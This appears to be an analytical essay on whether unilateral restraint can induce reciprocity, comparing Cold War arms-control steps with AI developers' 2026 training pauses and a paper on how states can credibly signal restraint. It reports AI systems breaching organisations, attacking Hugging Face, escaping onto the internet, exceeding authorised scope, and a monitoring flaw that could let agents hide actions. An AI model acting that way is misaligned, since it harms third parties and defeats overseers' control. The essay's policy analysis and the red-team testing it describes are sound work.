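The successful first steps were fairly visible and at least partly reversible, and they gave up weapons or tests that the first mover could spare. Bush could scrap artillery shells because he still had thousands of strategic warheads. Gorbachev's failed moratorium had most of these features too. The clearest difference is that in the successful cases the rival already had a reason to stop. The first step may then have mattered mainly by making it safe for the rival to do what it was already inclined to do.

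That pattern could easily be an illusion. Whoever fills in the fifth column already knows what is in the sixth, and can always find a reason for something a government did. The cases are also few, and nobody picked them at random. Leaders tend to make an offer when they think the other side is ready, and historians remember the offers that produced results. Even if these five were a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The Cold War record therefore can't show whether a country would be justified in being more than 60 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, as the earlier example from RAND's model required.

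### The AI pauses of 2026

AI developers held back several times in 2026:

| When | Developer | What it held back | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July and August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
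| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October | A research model had got onto the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

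The companies announced all of these themselves except the shelved release, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September.

The first three pauses followed accidents. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has to stop and find out why, whatever its rivals are doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training within two weeks. The pause was sensible, but closer to an airline grounding a faulty aircraft than to Kennedy's test halt. The shelved release is similar, since customers would have had good reason to avoid a model that exceeded its instructions. These cases don't show that a developer would give up a working product to encourage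 restraint in others.

Anthropic's delay is more like one of Osgood's steps. Dario Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that the company acted "proactively" and that six weeks is a long time when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The step is also easy to reverse. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

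Amodei said he aimed to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He hoped Anthropic's steps would be useful to others and asked Congress to bind everyone, but he did not make the offer Osgood would have wanted, which was to wait longer if OpenAI or Google waited too.

Outsiders also had trouble seeing the step. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and notes that the company first disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risk factors in its stock market listing documents. That makes the delay more believable, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, but a risk factor is an odd way to invite a rival to reciprocate. It is also unclear whether the delay hurt Anthropic much. The company released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, though index funds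 had to buy the stock that day anyway.

Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back before, delaying its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale, and started the commercial race that Anthropic had put off. Anthropic's delay was a sacrifice, but few people outside the company knew about it, so it could hardly have influenced anyone.

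### How other developers and Beijing responded

The clearest case of reciprocation in 2026 concerned oversight. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The labs may have been ready for this. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

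Outside evaluators have since reported on Anthropic and OpenAI. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its report in November, though Tech Trenches says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Both reviews began before the September pledges, so they can't be credited to Amodei's offer.

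Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training, and rivals responded more weakly to Anthropic's training delay. On 30 November, the day Amodei publicised the delay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind announced a matching delay. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on the website Freedom Bunker, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Google must have done most of its work on them before Anthropic disclosed the delay, so the releases aren't much evidence of how it responded. A few days is also too short to judge. Khrushchev answered Kennedy in five days, but in 1958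 it took seven months for all three powers to stop testing.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei describes a way for restraint to spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Rivals only need to compete for the same staff for this to work, even if they don't trust each other. It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, and it can't influence a laboratory in China much if that laboratory isn't hiring from the same pool. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that by leading the race to set an example, Anthropic also encourages others to race.

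The first reaction from Beijing was hostile. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold China back, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei had given it some grounds for this by urging Washington, in the same essay, to tighten export controls on chips and crack down on Chinese labs that copy American models. Whatever their merits, someone following Osgood would not announce those measures alongside a peaceful initiative. The newspaper accepted that losing control of AI was a danger, and said excluding China would increase it.

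Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement came out of a summit and was probably not a response to any company. By early December, neither China nor the United States had slowed its developers in response to the other.

### Making a state's restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, an act the paper calls "trampling". Patell and Guest worry that a frightened rival might otherwise start a war to stop the American project. The paper concerns a state that builds powerful AI and promises not to abuse it, but a state that slows down also has to convince its rivals that it is keeping its word.

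The precedents suggest two main difficulties for unilateral AI restraint. The first is that AI might change the balance of power so much that a promise made beforehand no longer binds. Kennedy's promise not to test nuclear weapons first was believable partly because the Soviets could resume testing as soon as he did. A country facing a vastly superior AI might have no comparable way to respond. The second is that a government's intentions can change. Ukraine received security assurances from Russia under Boris Yeltsin and had to rely on them under Vladimir Putin.

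Patell and Guest argue that making a sacrifice is a poor way to show good faith here if the state bears the loss whatever it does later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a war is worth 10 to a restrained state. An aggressive state gains the same 10, plus 20 from dominating its rivals afterwards. The restrained state would give up at most 10 for a gesture that prevented the war, but the aggressive state would give up as much as 30, so it can copy any gesture the restrained state would make.

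A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because only the aggressive state expects to incur it. In the example, the penalty would have to be more than 20. Damage to the state's reputation might not be enough, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may not care what others think. Patell and Guest suggest placing assets in escrow, which the state would lose if it broke its promise and get back if it kept it. But very powerful AI might make a country so rich that losing the assets wouldn't deter it.

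The strongest assurance would be to make the abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals reliable. An adversary would also have to check that the systems it knows about have these limits and that no secret systems exist. Even if it could, harmless-looking research by the permitted systems might lead to new weapons. And if nobody can retrain an AI to drop its limits, nobody can correct limits that turn out to be badly chosen, which could make loss of control more likely.

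A state that stops training more powerful models avoids some of these problems. While the pause lasts, new models aren't adding to its power over its rivals, so they keep their ability to respond. A pause also sets back an aggressive state more than a restrained one, because it delays the domination the aggressive state wants. That makes it harder to fake good intentions with a real pause than with money. The remaining difficulty is showing that the pause is real. A rival would need to rule out hidden data centres, and the Soviet biological programme shows how much a state can hide without inspections.

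The assurance doesn't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest note that an adversary may already doubt that AI could bring such dominance, that the United States is close to it, or that the United States would want to use it against others. Modest evidence of restraint may then be enough to persuade the adversary that war is unnecessary, and the assurance has to last only until the adversary catches up or finds another source of security. They recommend combining several measures, such as regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

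Restraint by a private company is harder for a rival government to interpret. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing still sees American labs this way, it may read a pause by Anthropic as a move by Washington, or dismiss the pause because Google is carrying on. A government that wanted credit for its companies' restraint would have to say publicly that it supported the pause, and would probably have to stop other labs from taking over the paused work.
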